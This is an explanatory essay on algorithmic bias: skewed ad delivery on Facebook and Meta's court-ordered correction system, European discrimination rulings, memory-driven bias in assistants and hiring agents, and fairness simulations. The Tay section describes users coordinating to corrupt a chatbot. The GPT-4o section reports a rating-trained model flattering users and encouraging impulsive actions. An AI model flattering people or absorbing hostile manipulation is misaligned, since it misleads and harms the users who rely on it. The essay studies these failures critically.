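Suppose an employer bids $5 per click for a mechanic's job ad, and the software predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. With a quality score of 0.02, the ad is worth 5 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12 in an auction to reach a man and 0.07 in an auction to reach a woman. If the best competing ad is always worth 0.10, the job ad wins every auction for men and none for women. If the best competing ad is equally likely to have any value from 0.04 to 0.14, the job ad wins 80% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. Men then make up 73% of the viewers, although the employer asked for the ad to be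 shown to everyone.

As with the tutoring website, the predictions could be perfectly accurate, and the women who would have applied still don't see the job.

### Identical targeting, different audiences

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Discrimination through optimization* by spending over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, including ads for eleven kinds of job. The job ads all ran for the same 24 hours, with the same budget and target audience, and differed only in text, picture and link. Each job had five versions of the picture, four showing people of different race and sex and one showing nobody.

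Facebook reports viewers' sex to advertisers but not their race. The researchers therefore built their audience from North Carolina's voter records, choosing white voters from some media regions and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's region indicated their race.

The audience for the lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for the taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads varied less, but the share of Black viewers ranged from 51% to over 72% depending on the property advertised.

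In separate tests with ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics, Ali and colleagues found that the skew was there from the start of the run, which suggests that Facebook had not learned these patterns from the first people who saw each ad. When they swapped the pictures of two running ads, the audiences also swapped within an hour, with no matching change in how often men and women clicked. They then made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. Among all US users, the audience was still about 60% men for ads with invisible "masculine" pictures, compared with about 45% for invisible "feminine" ones.

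Software must therefore have been classifying the pictures and predicting who would like them. Such predictions have to come from earlier data, most likely reactions to earlier ads. The experiments are strong evidence that Facebook's delivery produced the skew, but weaker evidence about when and from whom the system learned it, because they could not observe that learning.

### Ruling out qualifications

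One possible defence is that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. To control for qualifications, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann advertised pairs of jobs that need the same skills but are held by different proportions of women (*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, 2021). For example, 98% of delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's were men, while over half of those at the grocery service Instacart were women. The researchers also paired software jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller. If ad delivery depended only on qualifications, both ads in a pair should have reached the same proportion of women.

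The researchers ran each pair of ads on three audiences, on both Facebook and LinkedIn. In all nine Facebook trials, the ad for the employer with more women reached a significantly larger share of women. On LinkedIn, only one trial in nine showed a significant difference, and it was barely above the threshold.

The LinkedIn result is less conclusive than it looks. LinkedIn did not report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from their county, and LinkedIn hid the county for roughly a third or more of the viewers in the trials for which they gave a breakdown. In one of these trials, women were 49% of the identifiable viewers of the Domino's ad and 54% of those of the Instacart ad. That gap is in the predicted direction, but with only 900 identifiable viewers it could easily be due to chance. The comparison still shows that Facebook's skew was much larger and that a platform can deliver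 job ads without a large skew.

Most advertisers ask Facebook to find people likely to click or apply, so Facebook could attribute any skew to their instructions. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated the Facebook trials with a setting that only maximizes the number of viewers. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three trials for each kind of job still showed a significant skew, so advertisers could not eliminate the problem by choosing this setting.

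In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness bought job ads that did not target either sex. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that in France, women accounted for 93% of the views of an ad for preschool teachers and 6% of the views of one for mechanics. According to a CNN story carried by the US broadcaster KVIA, Global Witness found similar biases in the Netherlands, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. These tests did not control for qualifications, but they show that the skew was not confined to the United States.

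### Are women simply more expensive to reach?

The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker proposed a different explanation. They had advertised careers in science and technology and found that the ads reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click. According to Ali and colleagues, Lambrecht and Tucker hypothesized that women's higher click rates make them more valuable to advertisers, who bid more to reach them. An advertiser with an ordinary budget would therefore lose more of the auctions for women, even if the platform predicted the same interest from both sexes.

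In the earlier example, suppose the software predicts a 2% click rate for everyone, so the job ad is always worth 0.12. If the best competing ad is worth between 0.04 and 0.14 for men but between 0.06 and 0.16 for women, the job ad wins 80% of the auctions for men and 60% of those for women. Men then make up 57% of its viewers, even though the software has learned no stereotype about jobs.

Competition among advertisers does affect who sees an ad. Ali and colleagues ran one ad on daily budgets from $1 to $50 and found that the share of men among the people it reached fell from over 55% on very low budgets to under 45% on high ones. But competition cannot explain why two ads reach different people when they run at the same time, on the same budget, for the same audience, because both face the same competitors. The 2019 job ads and the 2021 pairs met these conditions, so they can separate the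 two explanations, which a study of a single ad cannot do.

If higher prices for women were the whole explanation, both French ads should have leaned towards men, but the ad for preschool teachers went almost entirely to women.

### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, and the two settled the same day. In the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to change how it delivers housing ads and to pay a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. That sum was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the main consequence was the new Variance Reduction System (VRS).

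The VRS compares two sets of percentages while an ad runs. The eligible ratio is each group's share of the audience the advertiser chose, with each person weighted by how many ads of any kind they saw in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is each group's share of the ad's views so far. "Variance" here means half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets. If the eligible ratio is 50% women and 50% men, and the ad has gone 60% to women and 40% to men, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%, which means a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio.

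This baseline depends on who already sees the most ads. If men receive 60% of all ads shown to an audience that is half female, the VRS counts a housing ad with 60% male views as balanced.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines surname, postcode and US census statistics to calculate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Meta's own account of the VRS, explains how the system avoids recording a race for each user. It collects viewers into batches, adds up the probabilities for each batch, adds random noise and keeps only the totals. For example, if 100 viewers each have a 30% probability of being Black, the batch adds about 30 Black views to the count.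 The noise affects the results most for ads that few people have seen.

For each user, the part of the VRS that adjusts auctions receives a numerical summary from a model that Meta trained on ad clicks, but not the user's sex or race. It also receives information about which groups have so far seen the ad too rarely. It has been trained in simulated auctions to identify when showing the ad to a user with a given summary is likely to reduce the variance. The summaries in effect serve as proxies for sex and race, and the skew they are used to correct may also have come from proxies.

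The VRS then multiplies the advertiser's bid by a fixed factor. In each auction, it raises the bid only if its separate controllers for sex and race both call for an increase. In the stronger of the two versions that Meta tested, it lowers the bid in all other cases. In the mechanic example, doubling the bid for women would raise the ad's value from 0.07 to 0.12, the same as for men.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions for two weeks on live ads. Compared with ordinary delivery, the stronger version reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for estimated race. The version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54% and 30%. Both did worse than in simulation, where the stronger version's reductions were 92% and 68%. The company attributed the gap to the demands of running the system live and to flaws in the simulator.

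In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed how many housing ads had to stay within each limit over every four-month period. Imana and colleagues list the targets:

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

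Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department accepted, checked Meta's compliance. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (July 2023) that Guidehouse had confirmed that the VRS met the agreed standards. Guidehouse had issued five reports by October 2024. But as Imana and colleagues point out, it recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and ran no test ads. It could therefore catch errors in Meta's calculations more easily than errors in the data.

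According to the Justice Department, court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The agreement's requirement that Meta run the VRS ended then too, unless the parties extended the agreement. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since.

### Balanced delivery to fewer people

In a 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues tested the VRS from outside Meta. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product rather than housing, because Meta requires real housing ads to carry the label and could have rejected unlabelled ones.

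Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the VRS, so there was less to correct. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the VRS on. This estimate partly assumes that the system works, but the fact that such different ads ended up with similar audiences still suggests that it does.

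On average, ads with the VRS on reached 9.8% fewer people and cost advertisers 12% more per thousand people reached. Differences in competition could account for some of this, because the two ads in each pair went to separate audiences to keep them from competing with each other. The researchers repeated each test on three audiences to reduce that risk.

A system can equalise delivery by showing an ad to more of the underserved group or to fewer of the other. In the mechanic example, doubling the bid for women lets the ad win 80% of the auctions for both sexes, while halving the bid for men lets it win 30% for both. Either change reduces the variance to zero, but the second, called levelling down, benefits neither group. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of the ad when the VRS was on.

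The settlement's targets would not reveal this, because they measure the balance of ad views, not how many people see an ad. In an extreme example from Imana and colleagues, delivery would be perfectly equal by the settlement's measure if 100 men each saw an ad once and one woman saw it 100 times.

The targets also count small and large ads equally. Meta may leave 19% of ads with at least 1,000 views above the 10% limit for race. Using data on political ads, the researchers calculated that the largest 19% of campaigns could account for 79% of all views. They did not find that Meta had chosen to leave its largest ads above the limit, but the agreement would have allowed it.

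There may be a cheaper way to achieve the same balance. The researchers split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most tests this reached more people in every group than the VRS did for the same money. An ordinary advertiser usually can't sort an audience by race, but Meta could use the estimates it already makes.

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to ads for jobs and credit, with no agreed targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43–44% of its viewers were Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without the VRS. The researchers tested only one ad on three audiences, but the results suggest that the correction was much weaker where no court supervised it.

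### The Dutch and French decisions

The Global Witness tests led to complaints in the Netherlands and France about job ads. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* says the Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, had requested the assessment with Global Witness. Once the evidence pointed to discrimination, the Institute expected Meta to show otherwise and found that it had not.

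HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reported that the Institute had ordered Meta to change its algorithm. That overstates the Institute's power, since its opinions are not legally binding.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies ensure that job ads do not discriminate, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Kumararajah notes in *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability for artificial intelligence* that Meta had three months to outline its measures. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported in early November that Meta rejected the decision. It is unclear whether Meta has since changed how it delivers job ads in either country.

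Meta had told the French watchdog that its algorithms simply aim to reach the people most interested in an ad. Napolitano reports that the company compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because anyone can buy a sports magazine, but a woman on Facebook has no easy way to find the mechanic's job that the system didn't show her. An employer who advertises in a sports magazine also knows which readers it has chosen, while Facebook's advertisers had asked to reach both sexes.

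Meta defends unequal delivery as a result of matching ads to people's interests, which is what the system was built to do. That defence is hard to reconcile with a claim that nobody could have foreseen the result. Neither body needed to prove that Meta had foreseen the skew, though, because indirect discrimination depends on a practice's effects and not on what its owner intended.

### How long correction took

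Facebook knew from the start that its system favoured some members of an audience over others. It told advertisers on its help pages that the system showed ads to the people most likely to respond. Outsiders did not know how much this divided audiences by race and sex, and only Facebook had the data to check directly.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint about Facebook's ad targeting and delivery in August 2018 and issued a formal charge on 28 March 2019. Facebook responded that the department had "no evidence" that delivery created discrimination. Less than a week after the charge, Ali and colleagues published such evidence. In a separate settlement, Facebook had agreed to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting people by age, sex or postcode. The researchers warned that this would not fix discrimination in delivery and could give delivery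 more influence over who sees the ads, because advertisers would choose broader audiences.

Meta launched the VRS for US housing ads around the start of 2023, nearly four and a half years after the department's complaint. The settlement gave Meta about six months to develop the system, and in the outside tests the VRS began to affect an ad within hours. Most of the delay therefore came before Meta was legally required to build a correction.

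Job ads have taken longer. The French decision came six and a half years after researchers first published evidence of skewed delivery, and Meta still disputed that it had anything to correct.

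## What have chatbots and assistants learned from their users?

Facebook's system learned from clicks. A chatbot can also learn from what people write to it and how they rate its answers. The best-known case is Microsoft's Tay, which the EDPS cited as an example against the Commission.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. It designed the chatbot to imitate a teenage girl and entertain young adults. According to Microsoft's description, quoted by Snopes (2016), the company built Tay from anonymised public data and material written by staff, including improvisational comedians. According to its profile, Tay would get smarter as people talked to it, so it could learn from anything strangers sent.

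Tay was soon posting abuse. *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016), a report by the news agency AFP, describes tweets that supported Nazis and insulted women and Black people. Tay also denied the Holocaust, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*. Microsoft took Tay offline less than a day after launch, by which time it had sent over 96,000 tweets.

It is unclear how much of this Tay learned from its users. Many of the worst posts were copies, because Tay would repeat a user's words on request, according to a report carried by the Italian site Zeus News. A system with the same feature that did not learn during use would have repeated them too. Tay also made some strange remarks unprompted in ordinary conversations. These are better evidence that users had changed its behaviour, but they could also have come from the public data Microsoft started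 with, and the tweets alone are not enough to tell which. Tay is therefore weaker evidence of bias learned in use than its reputation suggests.

Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said that it had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested the chatbot. It said that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the specific one that a group of users exploited in a coordinated attack. This defence is partly convincing, because developers can only test the tricks they think of, and thousands of users will think of more.

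Critics replied that the general outcome was easy to foresee. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) called it unsurprising and avoidable. Ingram reported an expert's list of possible precautions, such as blocking certain terms or having people check the replies for the first few days. The critics had the benefit of hindsight, but Microsoft's filters show that it expected some users to try to make Tay offensive. People checking Tay's replies could have stopped many attacks that nobody had predicted in detail. The critics therefore have the better case that this kind of harm was foreseeable, though Microsoft may well be right that the particular trick was not.

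### The GPT-4o update

Some of Tay's users set out to corrupt it. Nine years later, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, made the model too flattering, partly because of ordinary ratings from people who were not trying to corrupt it. Flattery is not bias between groups, but the case is relevant because OpenAI documented in unusual detail how user feedback produced behaviour that the company did not want.

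OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model is trained. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training shifts the weights towards answers with higher scores. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

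That diagnosis was an early one. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings, so exactly how much the ratings contributed to the problem is uncertain.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users got the new model in a trial release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests for launch measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the good figures against the testers' unease, and it chose to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

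The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same ratings as the training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on ratings produces flattery, which then scores well in a trial that counts ratings.

An update that favours one group of users over another could pass the same trial. Suppose 90% of users write in a majority dialect and 10% in a minority one, and 70% of each group are satisfied. An update raises satisfaction to 74% in the majority and lowers it to 50% in the minority. Overall satisfaction rises to 71.6%, so the result would support a launch unless somebody looked at the two groups separately.

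OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Because they all shared one central model, the company could remove the fault for everyone with one rollback.

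### Assistants that remember their users

Like chat assistants, AI agents could have memory by 2026, in the form of notes on past tasks. Agents carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a search engine. Developers can also retrain models often. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year.

Notes saved in memory can also encourage flattery. OpenAI said memory had made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In laboratory tests on science questions, *Recalling Too Well* found that three memory systems produced flattering answers two to four times as often as a plain record of the chat.

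Several other experiments have examined whether memory makes a model treat groups differently. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 33 multiple-choice questions about how somebody in a short scene would feel. In one scene, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the correct answer is joy. The user does not appear in the scenes, so the user's background should not affect the answers. The researchers put a user profile into each model's instructions, much as an assistant's memory would. They wrote 30 profiles in two versions, one with money and good connections and one with hardship and few resources.

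Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 91% of the questions correctly without a profile, 80% with an advantaged user's profile and 77% with a disadvantaged user's. Adding either profile lowered its accuracy far more than switching from the advantaged profile to the disadvantaged one. Six of the 15 models did significantly better for advantaged users, by about 1 to 5 percentage points. One model did significantly better for disadvantaged users, and the other eight showed no significant difference.

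Fang and colleagues then varied sex, age, religion and ethnicity in 81 combinations. The direction of the bias depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did better for Christian users than for Muslim ones, while the small model Qwen3 4B did much better for Muslim users. So a developer who changes the model behind an assistant can't assume that an earlier fairness test still applies, even if users' notes stay the same.

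These profiles stated the user's circumstances openly, which may exaggerate the effect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that highly explicit cues about a user's group produced more bias than subtler ones. But subtle cues can still matter. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested three models with conversations containing such cues for 13 groups. When a user talked about designing clothes, for instance, a model assumed the user was a woman. For several groups, these assumptions persisted even when the user had stated a different identity at the start. Hobbies in an assistant's notes can therefore act as proxies for sex.

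### Agents that remember whom a recruiter chose

An assistant that keeps notes on a recruiter's preferences poses a different problem, because its decisions affect other people. In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025) built such an agent with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and tested it with 1,000 simulated recruiters. Each recruiter had a history of shortlisting candidates from a collection of real biographies. The agent could use a summary of that history to write the search request, find 20 candidates and re-rank them.

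The researchers measured how much attention each sex would get from somebody reading down the list. A candidate at rank *r* gets a weight of 1 / log₂(*r* + 1), so first place counts about 4.4 times as much as twentieth. The table gives men's share of the total weight.

| How the agent made the list | Recruiter had chosen men | Recruiter had chosen women |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search, no memory | 83% | 61% |
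| Plain search limited to 10 men and 10 women | 53% | 52% |
| The same balanced list, re-ranked with memory | 58% | 40% |
| Memory used at every stage | 69% | 21% |
| Memory used at every stage, but sex left out of the search request | 68% | 30% |
| As above, with explicit signs of sex also removed from biographies and memory | 56% | 40% |

Memory did not cause all of the 48-point gap that appeared when it was used at every stage, since the plain search, which used no memory, had a gap of 22 points. That gap probably arose because the researchers matched the recruiters' histories to the balance of men and women in each profession, so recruiters who had chosen women were more often filling jobs held mostly by women. The balanced list is a cleaner test because it started out almost the same for both kinds of recruiter. Re-ranking it with memory opened a gap of 18 points.

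Removing explicit signs of sex narrowed the gap from 38 points to 16, though words such as "actress" and "husband" remained in the text. Gharat and colleagues also counted how often re-ranking placed more candidates of the favoured sex above better-matched candidates of the other. This happened in 77% of cases with memory at every stage, and in 57% after the explicit signs of sex were removed.

Personalisation made the lists more similar to the recruiters' earlier choices, with average similarity rising from 0.41 to 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers count this as a gain in usefulness. However, a list with more men will also score higher for a recruiter who has always chosen men, so some of the gain may come from bias.

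The experiment tests agents at a single point in time, when they already have a history. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed six models with three kinds of memory software over 100 exchanges. The simulated users asked ordinary exam-style questions, but up to 30% of these were set within a prejudiced story, such as a complaint that blamed a setback on some group. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the model score people who differed only in a trait such as race or age, on matters such as the salary they should get.

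The measure of bias was the standard deviation of the groups' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. When 30% of the questions were prejudiced, DeepSeek-V3.1's bias rose by 5.65 over 80 exchanges with one memory program and by 1.72 with another. If there were only two groups, a rise of 5.65 would mean that the gap between their scores had grown by 11.3 points. Claude 3 Haiku's bias rose by 0.72 with the first program, 0.23 with the second and 2.43 with a third. The bias therefore depends on the combination of model and memory program, and a developer who tests either one alone could miss it.

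Ma and colleagues also found that prejudice about one group often spread to others. For example, stories that portrayed poor people as unreliable were frequently associated with harsher scores for racial minorities. When a second model checked the memories and labelled the biased ones, the increase for DeepSeek-V3.1 fell by roughly half, but a weaker checker helped little and sometimes made things worse. Few real users would put prejudice into nearly a third of their questions, so the experiment shows what can happen under heavy exposure rather than what usually happens.

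### New biases from an agent's own results

An agent can also develop a bias that no user taught it. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game with four invented groups, including the Tufa and the Aima. In each of 40 rounds, the model was given a vacancy, chose an applicant from one of the groups and was told whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

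As in lending, the model gets only partial feedback. If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the model tends to choose a Tufa for the next similar job. That choice will usually seem right, since there is a 59% chance that the first five hires from any group all succeed. The feedback then gives little reason to try other groups.

The researchers measured how sharply the groups were sorted into jobs on an index from 0 (each group's hires are evenly divided among four types of job) to 2 (each group gets only one type). Random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 rounds leave some unevenness by chance. Human players scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more sharply than older and smaller ones, although newer models tend to do better on standard bias tests.

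When the researchers repeated the game 30 times with each model, the jobs each group ended up in varied widely. This suggests that the bias came mainly from early luck and not from the models' training. A developer could therefore have predicted that the agent would sort people by group, but not which group would get the worse jobs.

The game made sorting unusually easy. The applicants had no qualifications to compare, and because all groups succeeded equally often, a model lost no points by favouring one. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average. Asking the models in general terms to be fair helped less consistently than changing their goal. When Wu and colleagues offered a bonus for variety in hiring, almost all the models scored lower on the index than random hiring would, though Google's Gemini remained biased.

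### Why separate memories are hard to audit

An auditor can test a central model by asking it the same questions on behalf of thousands of invented people and comparing the answers by group. If an assistant instead keeps separate notes on each user, a test on a new account shows only how it treats a new user. To learn more, the auditor needs the notes, which are private and change with use.

One user's results, like those from a single cleaning robot, are too few to judge bias. Suppose a recruiter's agent considers 20 men and 20 women in a year and recommends 10 of the men and 7 of the women. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.7, below the four-fifths threshold, but chance could easily produce such a gap.

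Pooling data from many recruiters gives a larger sample but can hide bias. In the test with balanced lists, men got 58% of the attention from agents whose recruiters had chosen men and 40% from the other agents. If the two kinds of recruiter were equally common, the average would be 49%, and an audit of the whole service would show almost no difference between men and women. A woman applying to a firm whose recruiter favours men would still be at a disadvantage. To detect this, the company would have to compare recruiters with similar histories, or run the same test applications through copies of many users' memories.

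There is much less evidence from products in use than from the laboratory. Tay and the GPT-4o update affected real users, but the experiments on memory used invented profiles, histories or conversations, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) came closer to ordinary use by having 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini put set questions to their own accounts. The answers differed meaningfully from those the models gave in standard tests without any personal history, so tests on a model alone can miss how the personalised product behaves. Because the study compared real accounts with laboratory tests, it does not show whether the differences disadvantage any particular group.

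Simulated users may not be an adequate substitute for real ones. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four AI models could predict which parts of personalised research reports real users would dislike. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. The study concerned satisfaction, not discrimination, but an auditor who relies on AI judges to spot unwelcome personalisation could have the same problem. Outside researchers would need access to the personalised products, which *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* recommends that companies provide.

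## How much of this bias can be predicted before launch?

Predicting bias can mean foreseeing whether a system could become biased, through which mechanism, against which group, or by how much. A developer can be right about one of these and wrong about another. In the hiring game with invented groups, for instance, a developer could have foreseen the sorting but not which group it would disadvantage.

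The evidence supports far more confidence in predicting whether and how bias will arise than in predicting which group it will harm or how large it will be. The European Commission's phrase about an outcome that nobody could have anticipated does not distinguish the existence of a gap from its size, so it may be true only of the size. Knowing what a system will learn from is often enough to identify a likely feedback loop. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) classifies feedback loops as a way to anticipate how bias will develop. Predicting who will lose, and how much, also requires facts about people's behaviour that developers rarely have before launch.

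### Simulated policing

A developer can test a learning system in a simulation before releasing it. The developer writes rules for how the simulated people behave, lets the system make decisions about them, feeds the results back into the system, and repeats this for simulated months or years.

*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), simulated predictive policing in an invented city. FRA specified where crime really happens, how often residents report it, how easily officers notice it, and where patrols go. Only the patrols changed during a run. FRA assumed that police records contain a third of all crimes and that a patrol makes detection five times as likely.

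The first simulation had two districts with equal crime and started with 20% of the patrols in one and 80% in the other. When patrols followed each district's share of recorded crime, the split stayed at 20 and 80, much as in the urn model. FRA then replaced this rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method. After about 40 weeks, all the patrols were in the district that had started with 80%.

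FRA also started the naive Bayes version with equal crime and equal patrols, and it still ended up sending every patrol to one district. In ten runs, this was the first district five times and the second five times. The process took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. Anyone who ran this test before launch would have learned that a runaway loop was very likely and how it worked, but they could not have predicted which district would get the patrols and would have known very little about when.

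Real differences between districts make the direction of the bias more predictable. Patrols usually became concentrated where there was more crime. But when residents of one district reported crime much more often, or when crime there was easier to see, most patrols could go to that district even if it had less crime. The size of the reporting difference needed for this is uncertain, because FRA gives it as more than double in one passage and 20% or more in another.

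In the model in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance alone temporarily drives two equally placed groups apart. The gap can last if one group has even a very small advantage from network effects. A developer might have to measure that advantage before launch to know which group would fall behind.

FRA's second simulation had 25 neighbourhoods and sent most patrols to the few with the highest predictions. Real crime was the same everywhere, but five neighbourhoods started with more recorded crime. After a simulated year, predictions had risen for those five and fallen for the others. Even when the starting records were perfectly accurate, high-crime neighbourhoods ended up with exaggerated predictions, so cleaning the data before launch would not have prevented the problem.

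The two simulations give different impressions of how much history matters. The starting distribution of patrols was the least important factor in whether a loop formed in the first simulation, while historical crime records dominated the result in the second. The simulations did not measure quite the same thing, but a police force that ran only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its old records.

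FRA assumed that the amount of crime stays the same whatever the police do, whereas Jabri found that real patrols reduced serious crime. FRA also assumed that officers detect crime equally well in every neighbourhood, except where it deliberately varied this, and that nobody reviews the predictions before patrols go out. It acknowledged that real policing is more complex and that people would normally intervene. The mechanism does not depend on most of these assumptions, because it needs only patrols that record crimes which would otherwise go unrecorded, but the size of the gap depends on all of them.

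### How a fair-looking rule can do harm later

Developers often try to prevent bias by requiring a system to treat groups equally at each decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined what such a requirement does to the people it is meant to help. Their main example is a bank whose loans change borrowers' credit scores. The average change in a group's score is

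Δμ = Σ π(*x*) · τ(*x*) · Δ(*x*).

For each credit score *x*, π(*x*) is the share of the group with that score, τ(*x*) is the chance that the bank lends to a group member with that score, and Δ(*x*) is the expected change in that member's score if they get a loan. Multiplying the three for each score and adding up the products gives the expected change in the group's average score.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 25 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above 80%. The bank earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 9 on a default, so it needs a chance above 90% to profit on average. Of the 100 applicants in Group A, 20 have a 95% chance of repaying, 20 have an 85% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. Of the 1,000 applicants in Group B, 600 have a 95% chance and 400 have a 50% chance.

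A profit-maximising bank lends to 20% of group A and 60% of group B. If a rule requires it to lend to the same share of each group, it makes the most profit by lending to 60% of each, because group B is much larger. It then has to lend to 20 people in group A who have only a 50% chance of repaying.

| Share of group A that gets a loan | Average change in group A's score |
|---|---|
| 20% (profit only) | +3.75 |
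| 40% | +5.00 |
| 60% (equal shares) | −2.50 |

Some extra lending helps group A, but the equal-shares rule requires so much that the group's scores fall. The lower scores will also count against members of group A in the bank's next decisions.

Liu and colleagues proved that equal selection rates can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The same is true of equal opportunity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of each group's good borrowers. Neither rule is always safer. Maximising profit never lowers a group's average score if, as in this example, the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than borrowers need to expect a higher score.

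That last result depends on the model's assumptions, which limits its force as an argument against fairness rules. The model covers a single round of lending, and people whom the bank refuses keep their old scores, so a wrongful refusal does them no direct damage. The bank also knows how likely people with each score are to repay. If it instead underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, as a lender with little data might, fairness rules cause harm in fewer situations.

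Developers can use the formula to predict the direction and size of the effect if they have the right numbers, but otherwise they know only that harm is possible. Liu and colleagues similarly warned that intuition may be a poor guide to the long-term effects of fairness rules.

In a 2020 study, D'Amour and colleagues at Google simulated a similar bank over many rounds. *ML-fairness-gym*, an account of the work by co-author Srinivasan (2020), describes the set-up. Two groups start with different credit scores, and each repayment or default changes a borrower's score before the next round. One version of the bank maximises profit, while the other must also satisfy equal opportunity in every round.

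The equal-opportunity bank gave the disadvantaged group many more loans, but it also widened the gap in credit scores. Whether that group was better or worse off depends on which of the two is measured. Even an accurate forecast may therefore not settle whether the result is bias.

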